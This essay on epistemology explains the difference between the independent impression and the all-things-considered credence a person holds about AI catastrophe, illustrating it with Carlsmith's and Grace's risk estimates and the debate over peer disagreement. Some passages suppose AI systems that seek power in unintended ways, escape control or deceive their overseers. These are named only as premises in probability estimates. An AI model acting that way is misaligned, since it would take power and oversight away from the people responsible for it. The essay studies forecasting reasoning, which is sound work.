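# Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences about AI risk

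## Two probabilities one person can hold for the same event

Researchers, forecasters and company founders often state the danger from advanced artificial intelligence as a probability, such as a 2% or 40% chance of catastrophe. Most people who give such a figure could honestly give two, one that their own reasoning leads to and one that they believe after allowing for the views of people who disagree, some of them better informed. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), imagines a speaker who puts a claim at 0.8 "by my lights" but whose actual credence is 0.6 after taking account of what their peers think.

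Lewis's speaker is consistent. They believe 0.6, and 0.8 is what they would believe if they set aside everything they know about other people's opinions. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, call the 0.8 an *independent impression* and the 0.6 an *all-things-considered* belief or credence. Few people who publish figures for AI risk say which of the two they are giving, and the two can differ by much more than in Lewis's example.

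### Credence, p(doom) and odds

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. *P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as shorthand on the forum LessWrong and spread to newspapers in 2023. People differ in what they count as doom and what period they have in mind, so two people with the same p(doom) may agree about little.

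A credence about catastrophe also differs from the price at which a person would bet on it. This caused some confusion when a LessWrong user asked readers, in *When people ask for your P(doom)*, whether the number they gave by default was their "inside view" or their "betting odds". The user meant "betting odds" as a person's actual belief after factoring in other opinions, but one reply took the phrase literally and pointed out that a bettor who dies cannot enjoy the winnings. Another reply described a contract that costs $10 and pays $100 if the buyer dies in a car accident. A buyer who puts that chance at 20% and does not care what happens to the money after death should refuse the contract, even though its expected payout is twice its price. An observer who inferred the buyer's probability from the refusal would put it near zero.

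The *odds* of a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 and a credence of 0.6 is odds of 1.5. Odds make it easy to update on evidence. If an observation is *k* times as probable when a claim is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule multiplies the claim's odds by *k*. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

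Lewis's speaker went from odds of 4 to odds of 1.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.375 and changes their natural logarithm by −0.98. The peers' opinions therefore had the same effect as an observation about 2.7 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Evidence of the same strength would lower a credence of 0.10 to 0.04, and a credence of 0.01 to just under 0.004. The speaker's credence fell by 20 percentage points, while these lower credences would fall by 6 points and about 0.6 of a point.

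### Model output, independent impression, all-things-considered credence

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three quantities. A hypothetical analyst might think it 80% likely that someone will build AI systems more capable than people this century, 50% likely that such systems would then pursue goals their makers did not intend, and 25% likely that people would then fail to stop them. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10. That 10% is a *model output*, the probability an explicit argument gives before adjusting for the chance that the argument is wrong.

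The analyst then gives her own argument a 60% chance of being broadly sound, and thinks the risk is more like 2% if it is unsound. Her estimate becomes 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, or about 7%. This is her independent impression, which accounts for her own fallibility but not for anyone else's opinion. Later she learns that most of the people whose judgement she respects put the risk at 1% or 2%, and she settles on 4%, which is her all-things-considered credence.

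Let *H* be the catastrophe, *E* the analyst's own evidence and reasons, *M* the assumption that her argument is sound, and *D* what she knows about other people's beliefs. The model output is P(*H* | *E*, *M*), the independent impression is P(*H* | *E*), and the all-things-considered credence is P(*H* | *E*, *D*). These are probabilities of the same event given different information, so she can coherently hold all three even if they differ widely.

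Writers differ on what an independent impression should exclude. In *Independent impressions* (2021), the post from which many effective altruists know the term, Michael Aird excludes only what a person knows about other people's beliefs and how trustworthy those people are, so doubts about one's own reasoning still count. The LessWrong asker excluded more, defining "inside view" as what a person's models predict "before factoring in other opinions or the possibility of being completely wrong". The analyst should report 7% under Aird's definition and 10% under the asker's. Yet one respondent suggested "independent impressions" as a clearer name for the asker's "inside view", and another equated the two.

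This ambiguity hardly matters at 10%, but it matters a good deal for people whose arguments lead to near-certainty. If the analyst's steps had multiplied to 99%, the same doubts about the argument would have lowered her independent impression to 60%, and either figure could be called what she thought "before deferring to anyone".

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reserves "independent impression" for what a person would think if they deferred to no one, and suggests "it seems to me" for what they would think if they also didn't correct for their own biases. For example, someone might say that human-level AI seems to them to be just around the corner, while knowing that they are probably caught up in the hype.

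Two further usages can mislead a reader. Aaron Gertler's *EA Concepts: Share Impressions Before Credences* (2018) uses "credence" only for the number a person reaches after updating on others' views, and calls the earlier number an "impression"; here "credence" covers any degree of belief. And a contributor to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong discussion, contrasts "all-things-considered" p(doom) with p(doom) conditional on people building superintelligence soon with present techniques. There the phrase means *unconditional* and does not concern deference. If someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives under those conditions, a 20% chance of doom if it does, and no chance of doom otherwise, their unconditional p(doom) is 10%. Both the 20% and the 10% could be independent impressions.

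### Using someone's reasons and using the fact that they believe

*Deference* means changing one's credence because someone else holds a view, rather than because of the reasons they give. It is the only influence from other people that an independent impression excludes. Aird is explicit that an independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, so far as one knows them. Suppose someone reads a paper on how AI systems might deceive their overseers and finds its argument convincing. Their independent impression has changed, even though the argument came entirely from someone else. If they then learn that the paper's author puts the risk at 30%, and move towards 30% because the author is usually right, they have deferred.

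Lewis gives an example that isolates the difference. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at judging whether a certain tree is an oak. They argue until each knows every consideration the other has, and Adam still has a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. Adam's 0.8 is his independent impression, and it already takes Beatrice's reasons into account. Lewis argues that Adam should now move to 0.6, halfway between them. The only remaining reason for him to move is that an equally good judge looked at the same leaf shapes and was not persuaded.

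In a personal example, Aird's independent impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might plausibly be more likely than extinction, and that people should give such risks more priority than they did. Most others who had thought hard about existential risk did not seem to agree, so Aird's all-things-considered belief moved part of the way towards theirs. A commenter on the post pointed out that the others might know a persuasive argument that Aird has not heard, or might have hardly considered the matter. Until Aird can tell which, Aird can weigh only the fact that they hold their opinion. If someone explains the argument, Aird can judge it directly and take it into account in the independent impression.

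Independent impressions can be statistically dependent. Two people who have read the same book and found it equally convincing may each report an independent impression, without deferring to anyone, but their probabilities will still be based on mostly the same evidence.

### How the terms arose

The distinction got its name on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog. In April 2008 the programmer Hal Finney published *Conformity Questions*, about a reanalysis of a well-known psychology experiment in which everyone else in the room agreed on a wrong answer 12 times. A quarter of the subjects never went along with them, and only 5% did so every time. Finney was dismayed by how independent the subjects were, and argued that when eight people contradict one person's senses, the eight are usually right.

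If everyone took that advice, it would become hard to find out what anyone had seen for themselves. Rolf Nelson commented that people lacked an accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in the opinions of others. Finney responded at once with *Naming beliefs* (2008), which asked readers for a name for the beliefs people would hold if they gave no weight to other people's disagreement. Finney added that these beliefs are arguably more helpful to know, both for people who follow the majority and for those who don't.

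According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the term "independent impression", and Anna Salamon and others seconded it. Yudkowsky also suggested "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", and the economist Robin Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". The readers reached no clear agreement on which term to use.

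A year later, in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), Salamon and Steve Rayhawk looked for habits that would help accurate beliefs spread through a community, much as hand-washing keeps germs from spreading. They considered a rule that people should pass on only what they have checked for themselves, but judged its drawbacks far too great. They preferred Nelson's idea that people could share everything but distinguish their "individual impressions" from their "beliefs". People could then benefit from one another's evidence without mistaking their own evidence, repeated back to them, for confirmation.

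Little happened for the next eight years. In 2017 the researcher Katja Grace applied the distinction in several blog posts, and Lewis separately drew an equivalent one between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Claire Zabel pointed out the match in a comment on Lewis's essay. In September 2021 Aird collected the terms in a short post, without claiming originality, so that people could link to it when saying which probability they were reporting.

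### Hanson's objection

Salamon and Rayhawk defined an impression more narrowly than Aird later did, as resting only on evidence a person has verified. Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, called the proposal the most promising concrete suggestion in the post, then asked where the cutoff would fall, given "a whole range of indirection" in how evidence reaches people. Does a claim count as an impression or a belief if someone recently looked it up in an encyclopedia, or if they only vaguely remember looking it up long ago?

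This problem is worse for AI risk than for most encyclopedia questions. One person has run an experiment on a model. Others have read the paper about it, read only the abstract, heard a friend describe the result, or learned only that the friend came away worried. Almost nobody who estimates the risk has verified more than a small part of what the estimate depends on. Under a strict reading of the 2009 definition, most people would have no independent impression.

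Another commenter on the post mentioned that some languages build such grades into their grammar. Speakers of Eastern Pomo add one of four endings to a verb, depending on whether they know something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it or heard it from others. People can evidently mark how indirect their evidence is as they speak. But the four endings still divide a continuous range into categories, and a person asked for one probability has to combine evidence of every grade.

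Aird's version works better because it sorts evidence by what it is about rather than by how many people have passed it on. An experimental result is evidence about AI even at fifth hand, while the friend's worry is evidence about the friend. Hanson's point still has some force, since a person who trusts an encyclopedia is also taking someone's word. I think the sources still allow a distinction relative to a particular claim.

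A person can form an independent impression of whether AI will cause a catastrophe while relying on others for how fast computing power grows or what a given experiment found. They only need to leave out other people's credences in the catastrophe itself and in nearly equivalent claims. This is enough to prevent one judgement of the risk from being counted several times as people adopt it from each other.

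The line between an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence is not sharp. If someone estimates the probability of doom from AI using a colleague's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, a large part of that estimate comes from the colleague, and they would do well to mention it.

The two beliefs can also blur together in one person's mind. Commenters on Aird's post doubted that anyone can keep them apart for long, and one thought that independent beliefs would "almost certainly" absorb some influence from peers. Finney describes an independent impression as what one *would have* believed, so a person who has spent years among worried or dismissive colleagues has to estimate it. That estimate can be wrong by enough that a reported gap between 0.31 and 0.30 probably means nothing, though a gap between 0.8 and 0.6 can still be meaningful.

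### Inside and outside views

Many people express this distinction with the older terms *inside view* and *outside view*, which originally meant something else. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo studied how people predict the course of their own projects. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, including its plans and likely scenarios, a habit they blamed for overly optimistic forecasts. A forecaster who takes the outside view largely ignores those details and looks at the statistics of similar cases.

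Choosing between the inside and outside view is separate from choosing whether to defer to other people. For example, in 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making in Israel. After about a year, he asked each member to write on a slip of paper how many more months the team needed to complete a draft. A member who thought about the chapters left to write was taking the inside view. A member who thought about how long other curriculum teams had needed would have been taking the outside view. In either case, using slips kept the members from deferring to one another's estimates.

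The terms later lost this precision. Kokotajlo listed the things people had called an "outside view" in conversation. They included the original method of counting similar cases, but also trend extrapolation, corrections for bias, suspicion of weird-sounding claims, and deference to the views of many people. His list for "inside view" included deference to a few trusted people. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both lists. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a class of similar cases.

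An example from Lewis shows how deference can get grouped with base rates. A mother plans to make easy money by betting against Google's shares, and Lewis lists what her child might say to stop her: that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information, that day traders as a group make little money, and that the whole family thinks it a bad idea. Lewis treats these objections together because each places the mother in a population and considers how often people like her turn out to be right. But the difference between them matters when interpreting a probability. Giving weight to the family's opinion is deference, while the record of day traders is a base rate, which the mother could look up and apply without considering what anybody thinks of her plan.

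Likewise, someone who estimates AI risk by starting from how often major new technologies have caused mass death within fifty years of their invention has taken an outside view without deferring to anyone, so the resulting number belongs in their independent impression. When a reader suggested the names "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", Aird replied that independent impressions can rest on outside views, and that the peers one disagrees with may be relying on inside views of their own.

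| | Worked out oneself | Taken over from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **From the details of the case** | Tracing the steps by which an AI system might escape control | Adopting the figure of a researcher who has traced them |
| **From how similar cases turned out** | Counting the effects of past technologies | Adopting the figure of a forecaster who has counted them |

Everything in the left-hand column can inform an independent impression, while the right-hand column is deference. Someone who reports "5% on the outside view" could be using something from either column, or could just mean that the whole subject sounds far-fetched. Kokotajlo suggests dropping both phrases and naming the method, whether that is a reference class, a trend, an intuition, or deference to a particular group.

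## Working out a number from your own reasoning

In a 2023 talk, Katja Grace advised people to make their own guess about AI risk before combining it with everyone else's, or at least to make it separately. She worried about information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, and the view spreads to far more people than have examined it. A community is safer from this if many members have thought the question through. She also thought that people who understand why something is a problem find it easier to stay motivated and to see what they could do about it.

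She did not promise that a private guess would be more accurate, and she told anyone who wanted to act on a number to listen to other people too. Guessing first gives people a figure whose parts they can defend, and they can change each part separately if it turns out to be wrong.

To estimate a probability from their own reasoning, a person specifies the event and the date, then breaks the claim into conditions that must all hold. They give each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. They multiply these probabilities, then adjust the result for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

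### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through these steps. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He defined an existential catastrophe as anything that drastically reduces how well civilisation's future could realistically go, whether or not people die out. He left out disasters in which people misuse AI, so his result is not a total p(doom).

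| Premise, assuming all those above it | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
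| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the credences is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise 65% because, if the second and third are true, people are probably building dangerous systems that some of them will be tempted to use. His credence that the first four premises are all true was 14%. Someone who used 14% for the fourth premise would count their doubts about the first three twice and get a final figure of about 1% instead of 5%.

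Carlsmith then added "maybe" a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit the premises, and called this adjustment especially unprincipled. When he used low values for every premise, the product was about 1%, and when he used high values, it was about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. Unlike the 2022 estimate, this one had no deadline, so readers cannot tell how much of any increase comes from the longer period.

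### Allowing for a wrong argument

Let *m* be the probability that an argument is broadly sound, *p* the risk it implies, and *q* the risk if it is unsound. The corrected figure is *mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*. The hypothetical analyst in the previous section used this formula to go from 10% to 7%.

Most people make this correction intuitively. Carlsmith had a background sense that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and he tried to build that doubt "hazily" into his premises. His 5% is therefore closer to an independent impression than to a bare model output, though nobody can say how much that doubt lowered it.

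Grace publicly corrected her own guess. She pictured AI as a vast new supply of thinking and asked how much of it would serve bad goals. She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents, or systems with aims of their own, and that half of these agents would have bad aims. She also guessed that agents would control half of their own effort and a fifth of the other systems' effort. On these guesses, the share of AI thinking that serves bad goals is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 14%.

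But 14% is an average share of the thinking, and she wanted to know how often the bad share would exceed the good one. In a fuller model, that happened in 27% of possible futures. She then lowered the figure to 18%, because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and people might own whatever their AI systems earned. After allowing for other scenarios, she reached an overall figure of 19%, but warned that she might change it the next day.

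Some numbers reached this way need a much larger correction. A writer who argued in 2026 that p(doom) is a dumb meme tried to tell a concrete story in which people develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than they are) and the result is good. The writer could not do it without fudging or assuming some mysterious breakthrough, and called this a p(doom) of 100% "in that sense". After allowing for ignorance, the writer believes the actual probability is much lower.

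A 100% credence in AI catastrophe is unusable. Its odds are infinite, so under Bayes' rule no evidence could lower it, not even decades of living safely alongside superintelligence. Failing to think of a way to avoid catastrophe is some evidence that there isn't one, but people also fail to foresee solutions that exist. Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence in catastrophe and thinks that, if there were a way to avoid it, they would have a 70% chance of missing it. If they find none, their credence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59%.

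The writer's independent impression lies somewhere between their two figures, because doubting one's own imagination is not deference to other people. The writer thinks the 100% is the right figure to contribute to an average of many people's estimates, since it contains nobody else's opinion. The independent impression would be a better contribution, because the writer does not believe the 100%.

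Very low estimates need the same treatment. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban the research that would make it that powerful, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk over the next few thousand years is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets a risk of 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high.

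The three philosophers think 90% for every layer is too optimistic. Even someone who accepts that figure should have some doubts about the scheme. If they think there is a 5% chance that the scheme is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 10% in that case, their overall estimate of the risk rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Nearly all of that 0.5% comes from the possibility that the scheme is wrong, so estimating the layers more carefully would hardly change it.

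### Too many steps, or too few

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of multiplying many probabilities together the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. The product is 1.6%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the same case, says a low initial figure might have been reasonable. The error was to treat a candidate who had passed four stages as no stronger than before.

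An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an observer thinks it 20% likely that a candidate has deep support, which would give him a 90% chance of passing each stage, and 80% likely that he does not, which would give him a 40% chance. Before the first stage, the probability of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as Silver's. But the probability of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, and a candidate who has passed four has a 72% chance of passing the other two.

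Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are linked in the same way. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably been handling warnings badly, and that makes a complete loss of control more likely.

People also tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any conclusion towards zero by listing more stages. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who reached a low figure in five stages, points out that even 90% at every stage gives only 59% overall. Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous" example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman conceded that people can misuse the method. But when a conclusion really does need five separate things to happen, its probability depends on all five, whether or not the person estimating it lists them.

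The number of steps explains less of the disagreement about AI than this dispute suggests. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% much too low. Soares multiplied three premises, at 85%, 95% and 95%, to get 77%. Carlsmith also tried a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He warned that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of his original six premises, but he and Soares clearly disagree more about AI than about how to calculate the risk.

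A list of premises can also be too narrow. The product leaves out every route to disaster that breaks one of the premises, which is why Carlsmith called his result a lower bound for power-seeking AI. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that small overestimates accumulate when you add up routes instead. Ten separate routes at 2% each make 20%, but someone who rounds each up to 5% gets 50%.

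A useful check is to estimate the conclusion's probability directly and compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities. The firm Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with accurate records on short-range questions, and asked each of them whether their two figures differed. Carlsmith (2023) reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their median credences for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the whole claim was 1%. A group's medians for the premises may not multiply to its median for the conclusion even when every member is consistent, but a person whose own two figures differ fivefold has a mistake to look for.

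### Other people's premises and other people's figures

Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise on colleagues' investigations and expert opinion as well as his own forecast. He could hardly have avoided relying on others, and he told readers with different forecasts to use their own. But someone who takes a premise from other people and later defers to the same people about the conclusion risks counting their opinion twice.

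Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that very powerful AI arrives this century and a 20% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, which gives an overall risk of 8%. Her colleagues say 80% and 30%, which gives 24%. If she wants to give their view as much weight as her own, she should move halfway, to 16%. But if she has already adopted their 80%, the figure she thinks is independent will be 16%, and moving halfway from there will take her to 20%. That is three-quarters of the way from her own 8% to their 24%, though she believes she has moved half.

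She can avoid this by keeping the borrowed premise separate. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his last five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is his estimate of the risk given that such systems are possible by 2070. Anyone can multiply that by their own probability that the systems will be possible by then.

Other people's totals are harder to set aside once you know them. In a discussion of his draft, Carlsmith listed the public estimates most salient to him: 10% by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord, and medians of 5% from two surveys. His own six probabilities also multiplied to 5%. That may be a coincidence, but a person who knows roughly what others have said can adjust six rough probabilities towards a similar total without noticing. One sign of this is wanting to change a premise's probability only after seeing the product. Writing down every probability before multiplying helps, as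 the paper slips helped Kahneman's curriculum team.

People also absorb other people's conclusions through the arguments they happen to hear, since even someone who judges each argument fairly may have heard a lopsided set. Grace suspected that the people who collected the arguments about AI risk were more eager to explain why AI is dangerous than to check whether it might be safe. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were "heavily" selected for being worried about it.

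### A number that does not feel true

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith described what was wrong with his 5% estimate. Combined with the 65% probability he gave to powerful AI systems by 2070, it implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

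A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, had similarly restated the 5% as 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. This struck the reader as "an awful lot of confidence". The two figures are equivalent, but people may accept one and balk at the other.

Carlsmith's worry rests on the rule that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose credence is 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%.

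In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their credence in doom should already be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If they say 10% because the danger feels remote, they have failed to account for alarm they can predict they will feel later.

Worry can grow without anyone having made a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. The crew think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. A sign halfway there will tell them if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, as they expected. A rise from 8% to 50% would need further explanation.

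Fear can also be wrong. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem likelier once they board, and should not raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen much more of it. This is reasonable, but a feeling is still not a measurement of the risk. When a number doesn't match a feeling, it is best to recheck the premises. Carlsmith more than doubled his figure soon after publishing it. He was not sure that new evidence justified the change, and thought he might simply have been wrong the first time. If so, he thought it was best to say "oops".

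### How independent is independent enough?

Nobody's impression of AI risk is completely free of other people's influence. When Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic, he remarked that people are "quite epistemically permeable" to those around them. He was glad he had formed and published many of his core views before joining, which lets him compare his later views with them.

A more modest standard is attainable. The critic of the five-stage estimate wanted the blogger to judge the world he could see and accept whatever probability resulted, rather than adopt the critic's confidence. An impression can meet this standard even if it uses premises taken from other people, as long as none of those premises is someone else's credence in the catastrophe.

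People can test whether their independent impression comes from their own reasoning by imagining that the colleague they most respect has changed their mind about the risk overnight and given no reason. Their all-things-considered credence should probably change. If their independent impression would change too, it is partly based on the colleague's opinion.

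## Deciding how much weight to give other people's beliefs

How far you should move your all-things-considered credence towards someone else's depends on how reliable you think they are compared with you. It also depends on whether your own view deserves extra weight just because it is yours, and Lewis thinks it doesn't.

### Lewis's case for strong modesty

Almost everyone accepts some modesty about their own beliefs. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday, and sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put theirs out, should at least wonder whether they have the wrong day. Lewis argues for a much stronger modesty, in which your own impression that a claim is true counts for no more than the same impression in an equally reliable person. If 99 other people are as reliable as you are, your impression should, on this view, get a hundredth of the weight.

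Adam and Beatrice, the equally good judges who disagreed about an oak, still have credences of 0.8 and 0.4 after hearing each other out. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows their credences and that they are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should split the difference and say 0.6. If they disagreed in this way about ten thousand trees, he would expect smaller errors from splitting the difference each time than from always siding with Adam. Adam knows as much about their reliability as Oliver does, so he should say 0.6 too.

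Adam might object that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver has not. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his judgment of the leaves. If Adam splits the difference and then moves the result back up because the leaves still look convincing, he counts them twice.

The case for averaging people's guesses gets stronger with more people. If the guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error 1/√*n* times that of a single guess. The error is about a third as large with ten people and a tenth as large with 100. People who share books and friends make some of the same errors, so averaging their guesses helps less.

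Some people are also more reliable than others. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial.

Lewis imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all agree about some claim. Overnight they lose some of their knowledge and ability, pick up various biases, and forget what they believed. To recover yesterday's answer, they should correct for any bias they can identify and give more weight to those who kept more of their ability. If the more capable people tend to have higher credences, they should extrapolate that trend. The result is what Lewis means by an idealised expert consensus, and a modest person tries to estimate this rather than take a poll.

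### Equal weight, independence and total evidence

Lewis draws on a debate among philosophers about *epistemic peers*, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. Adam Elga defends the *equal-weight view*. On this view, when you disagree with someone, your probability that you are right should be the one you would have given, before considering the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed. With a peer, that probability is 50%.

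Elga supports this with an example about horse races. Suppose you and a friend judge the races equally well, as far as you know, and disagree about 100 of them. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time, you could conclude that you had probably been right in about 70 of the disputes and were therefore the better judge. Elga thinks it absurd that you could learn this without checking any of the results.

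The view does not require people to take every answer seriously. If you work out that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you can stick with $28, because you would have expected in advance that an answer you found insane was probably wrong. This exception is less useful for AI risk, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% may each find the other's figure insane, and those reactions are little help in working out who is wrong.

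In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen identifies *Independence* as the principle that divides the two sides of the debate. Under this principle, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own view of a claim when you judge how far to trust someone else's view of it. Without this principle, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts by pointing out that they had reached the wrong answer.

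Under independence, someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% cannot use superforecasters' low estimates of that risk as a reason to distrust them, though this is a common move in arguments about AI. An acceptable reason would be that the superforecasters were wrong about something that has since been settled.

Giving a peer's estimate equal weight can mean becoming more confident than either of you was, rather than averaging. Lewis borrows an example from Finney in which two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and estimate the chance that both are heads. Each sees heads and reports 1/2. Each can then work out that the other also saw heads, because a person who saw tails would have reported 0, so both should move to 1. In a more ordinary case from Christensen, you reach 0.92 after allowing for your own mistakes, and a peer separately reaches 0.91. You then have less reason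 to suspect a mistake and should go above 0.92.

The best-known opponent of equal weight is Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one peer says 0.2 while the other says 0.8. If both move to 0.5, the first peer's better handling of the evidence makes no difference. Now suppose the evidence still supports 0.2, but the peers say 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal-weight view as Kelly understands it, they become reasonable by settling on 0.8, even though the evidence supports a much lower credence. On Kelly's alternative, the *total-evidence view*, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and what their peers think of it.

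Christensen agrees that the pair at 0.8 are not being reasonable. But they responded correctly to the disagreement after misjudging the rest of their evidence, and a rule about disagreement can't correct every earlier mistake.

Christensen and Kelly still disagree about what Right's credence should be. An outsider who saw the evidence and both opinions should end up below 0.5, and Kelly thinks Right should too. Christensen thinks Right should go all the way to 0.5, because another person's answer can serve as a check on your reasoning in a way that your own answer can't.

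Kelly's view is hard to apply, since Right and Wrong each think they have judged the evidence correctly. But it gives them both a reason to go back to the evidence before compromising. It also explains why people who have all misread the same arguments about AI do not become reasonable by agreeing with each other.

### Whether modesty defeats itself

Lewis admits that strong modesty is unpopular among the people a modest person would consult about it. Only a minority of epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) and a minority of Lewis's cleverer friends accept views like it. A modest person should therefore, apparently, defer to the majority and reject strong modesty.

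Lewis offers only partial defences. One is that the majority may mean that people are entitled to keep their views, not that doing so makes them more accurate. Another is that milder kinds of modesty face the same problem, and the theories that avoid it tend to be the least plausible, such as one that tells people to ignore which day their neighbours put the bins out. For now, Lewis would be modest about everything except modesty itself, and concedes that this is inelegant.

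Elga proposed a similar exemption, arguing that a rule that can recommend abandoning itself is inconsistent. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) thinks the exemption undermines the reason for being modest. Two randomly chosen philosophers are likely to disagree on about half of the 100 questions in a large survey of the profession. A philosopher who is confident of being right about most of those questions, or fully confident about modesty, must claim extraordinary luck or talent.

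Christensen would let modesty apply to itself. He imagines Modini, a student who believes modestly. Some older students tell her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their own fallibility, and their seniority convinces her. She now thinks her modest beliefs are probably irrational, but she keeps them.

A modest person could explain that she would rather be right than rational, since she expects people who ignore their fallibility to be wrong more often. Christensen finds this explanation appealing but does not think modesty can depend on it, because a modest person might also defer to others about what makes a credence accurate.

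Suppose someone accepts that a credence's inaccuracy is its distance from the truth, where 1 means true and 0 means false. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a credence of 0.6 in heads has an expected inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while certainty of heads has an expected inaccuracy of only 0.40. Yet 0.6 is plainly the right credence, even for this person.

Christensen concludes that Modini needs no theory of accuracy. If she learned she was short of oxygen, she should doubt her arithmetic, because people short of oxygen get sums wrong. Learning that the older students would call her credence irrational gives her no such reason to think it mistaken.

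This answers the self-defeat objection better than an exemption does. It also means nobody should be very sure how much to defer, including people who defer heavily.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

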